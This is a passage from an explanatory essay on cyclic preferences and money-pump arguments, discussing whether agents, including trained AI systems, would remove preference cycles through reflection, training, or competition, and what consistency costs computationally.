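The agent has to detect the inconsistency in its actual preferences, which an observer may not be able to see. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. Grace argues that if the program in fact prefers better memberships and more money, but weighs these preferences differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change,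 even if an observer could explain its behaviour by saying that it likes this sequence of purchases.

The third condition is open to doubt. After three paid swaps, the greedy coffee drinker holds A₇ (cup A and $7) and would rather have A₁₀, which seems to be a reason to reform. But she also preferred C₉ to A₁₀, B₈ to C₉ and A₇ to B₈. AI Impacts points out that an agent in her position might chain these preferences together and infer that losing the money was good, since it was equivalent to a series of exchanges that were each good. Grace doubts that a genuinely inconsistent creature should necessarily want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

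The drinker has a reason to trust the direct comparison, because A₁₀ and A₇ differ only in money and she has no competing concern that favours A₇, whereas each swap along the way traded taste against sugar. So if she looks back at the whole series, she will naturally regard it as a mistake. A greedy agent doesn't look back, and Jesse Richardson points out in an online discussion that such an agent gets what it prefers at every step, so it is unclear why it would care that it keeps losing money.

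### Thornley's dilemma

In the same discussion, Thornley raises a dilemma for the idea that agents will change their own preferences. An agent that knows a better option is available can avoid the loss without changing its preferences, and an agent that doesn't know has nothing prompting it to change them. He compares the second agent to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to him, would have won.

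Thornley had preferential gaps in mind, and both halves of the dilemma are weaker when applied to cyclic preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker pays to keep cup A even though she knows she could keep it for free. Knowing about the better option protects her only if she can stick to a plan. If she can't, but can edit her preferences, she has a clear reason to reverse her preference for C over A before the first offer.

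The second half fails if the agent can learn from experience. An agent with a gap in its preferences may never learn that it missed an improvement. But an agent that has paid to go round a cycle has the same cup as before and less money, so it can discover the loss by counting its money, even if it foresaw none of the offers.

But she need not give up her cycle. In *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, David MacIver suggests that an agent could adopt a rule to stop trading a good once it notices that someone is money-pumping it. Its answers to isolated questions would still form a cycle, but a trader could not keep profiting from the agent. An agent that notices a loss has a reason to change something, and a new trading rule may be easier to adopt than a new preference.

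### Which preference would go?

An agent that does decide to remove a cycle must choose how. Three of the six possible rankings require the coffee drinker to reverse one preference, and the other three require her to reverse two. Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their former selves, but with less conflict. In her example, a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. This suggests that the drinker will reverse only one preference, but not which one.

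Every choice has a drawback according to the agent's present preferences. Adam Bales, a philosopher who has examined whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation, considers an AI system that has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and is designing its successor. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying for something worse.

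The cheapest repair depends on which choices the agent expects to face. Suppose the drinker would pay $1 to have A rather than B, $2 to have B rather than C, and $3 to have C rather than A. She expects ten choices between A and B, four between B and C, and one between C and A. The table shows what each repair would cost her, judged by her present preferences and excluding anything she might later pay for swaps.

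| Preference she reverses | New ranking | Cost of each changed choice | Number of choices | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B ≻ C ≻ A | $1 | 10 | $10 |
| B over C | C ≻ A ≻ B | $2 | 4 | $8 |
| C over A | A ≻ B ≻ C | $3 | 1 | $3 |

She should reverse her strongest preference, because she will rarely have to act on it. But if she expects traders to take less than $3 from her in total, she is better off keeping the cycle. This calculation only works if she can add up the strengths of her preferences across separate choices, which not every agent with cyclic preferences could do.

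A repair can also leave her inconsistent in another way. If she becomes indifferent between A and C, she has the third coffee drinker's preferences, which contain no cycle but still leave her open to a money pump that uses gambles. With a fourth cup, D, a repair can also create a new cycle. Suppose she also prefers C to D and D to A. Her preferences among A, C and D form a ranking (C ≻ D ≻ A) until she reverses C ≻ A, which turns them into the cycle A ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A. So an agent that fixes one cycle at a time can create others. To be sure of making progress, it must check each change against its remaining preferences.

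### Training

Richardson's own explanation for why a capable agent would not go in circles is that some process has penalised its losses. John Wentworth and David Lorell describe such a process in *Why Not Subagents?*. An agent may trade greedily even though whatever set its preferences beforehand was not greedy. That could be a designer, evolution, or a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network to improve its score. Their essay is mainly about incomplete preferences, but the idea applies at least as well to cycles, because the agent doesn't have to notice anything or want to change.

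Suppose a developer trains a program to trade coffee and scores it by the money it has left. A greedy program with a preference cycle loses $3 on every lap, so training will favour any change that prevents this loss. The program might come to rank the cups, which would remove the cycle. It might instead keep the cycle and avoid the pump by learning to plan, to refuse the third swap or to refuse every swap.

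Suppose the score also includes a fixed value for each cup, say 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The program then loses points whenever it chooses C over A, even if nobody tries to exploit it. Training will push it towards the score's ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C. This is a better reason than the money pump to expect trained systems to have few cycles, and it predicts which preference in a cycle training will reverse. But it depends on the developer having a consistent score. People's pairwise judgments can form a majority cycle, and a developer who trains a model directly on those judgments, as in the Nash learning described earlier, has no ranking to impose.

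Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that this is no longer the traditional coherence argument. That argument was supposed to show that an advanced agent would become a utility maximizer even if its designers had not made it one, because it would see that nothing else avoids dominated strategies. If the designers are the ones removing inconsistencies, they can also decide to leave some in place. This seems right, although developers have only partial control over what training produces.

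Training also mostly affects choices like those that come up in training. The evidence from language models is consistent with an uneven effect. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, but *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which varied the details of the statements that models had to compare, found no steady improvement with size. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%.

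### Competition

Competition could remove preference cycles even if no agent changed its preferences. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) repeats the suggestion that markets may drive out agents with intransitive preferences. An agent that keeps paying to get back what it already had will have less to spend than its rivals, and may eventually go out of business or lose its users.

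Bales offers a counterexample from business. A company board that decides by majority vote can have a preference cycle of the kind Condorcet found, even if each member has a consistent ranking of the options. Many boards vote this way, and harsh competition between companies has not eliminated the practice. Bales concludes that the cycles either do little harm or bring benefits that outweigh the harm. Boards can also avoid trouble by refusing to reopen settled questions, which would be another case of a rule that protects an agent while its cycle remains.

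To exploit a cycle, someone must know about it, want to exploit it and have the goods to offer. If an AI system's cycle involves a rare mineral, only someone who can supply the mineral can pump the system. And an agent with a perfect ranking is still open to fraud, threats and better-informed traders. Bales argues that developers might therefore protect a system better by improving its financial judgment than by removing its last few cycles.

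He also questions whether greater intelligence makes cycles less likely. Researchers have observed that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, while people violate them in various ways. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more differences between its options, and so has more preferences to keep consistent. The coffee drinker, for example, would have no cycle if she ignored either taste or sugar.

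### What consistency costs

MacIver thinks that people who use money-pump arguments consider the benefits of transitive preferences but forget the drawbacks. He compares giving up intransitive preferences for fear of a money pump to staying indoors for fear of an attack. Most people who ask about an agent's preferences are neutral or want to cooperate. But transitivity requires the agent to know how all its options compare, which he thinks can involve solving NP-hard problems. No known method solves such problems quickly in every large case.

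An agent can have transitive preferences with very little computation by giving each option a number and picking the higher one. Even ranking pizzas alphabetically would work. It is harder to find a ranking that reflects what the agent cares about. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs to compare and 161,700 sets of three, any of which might form a cycle. Finding the ranking that overrides the fewest pairwise preferences is NP-hard. An agent can settle for a rougher ranking, but it will then sometimes choose an option that it would have rejected after carefully comparing the two. Whether that is worse than occasionally going round a cycle depends on how often the agent faces each kind of situation.

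Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if a powerful machine can't detect that it is going in circles, people won't be able to either, so the machine will still look consistent to them. Bales similarly suggests that AI systems might behave like expected utility maximizers mainly in the situations they are most likely to meet, or in those where people could exploit them.

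This prediction is more plausible than the original, but it is more about losses than cycles. People could still find a cycle by asking the machine to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A, without trading anything. The machine might give cyclic answers every time and still never pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with.
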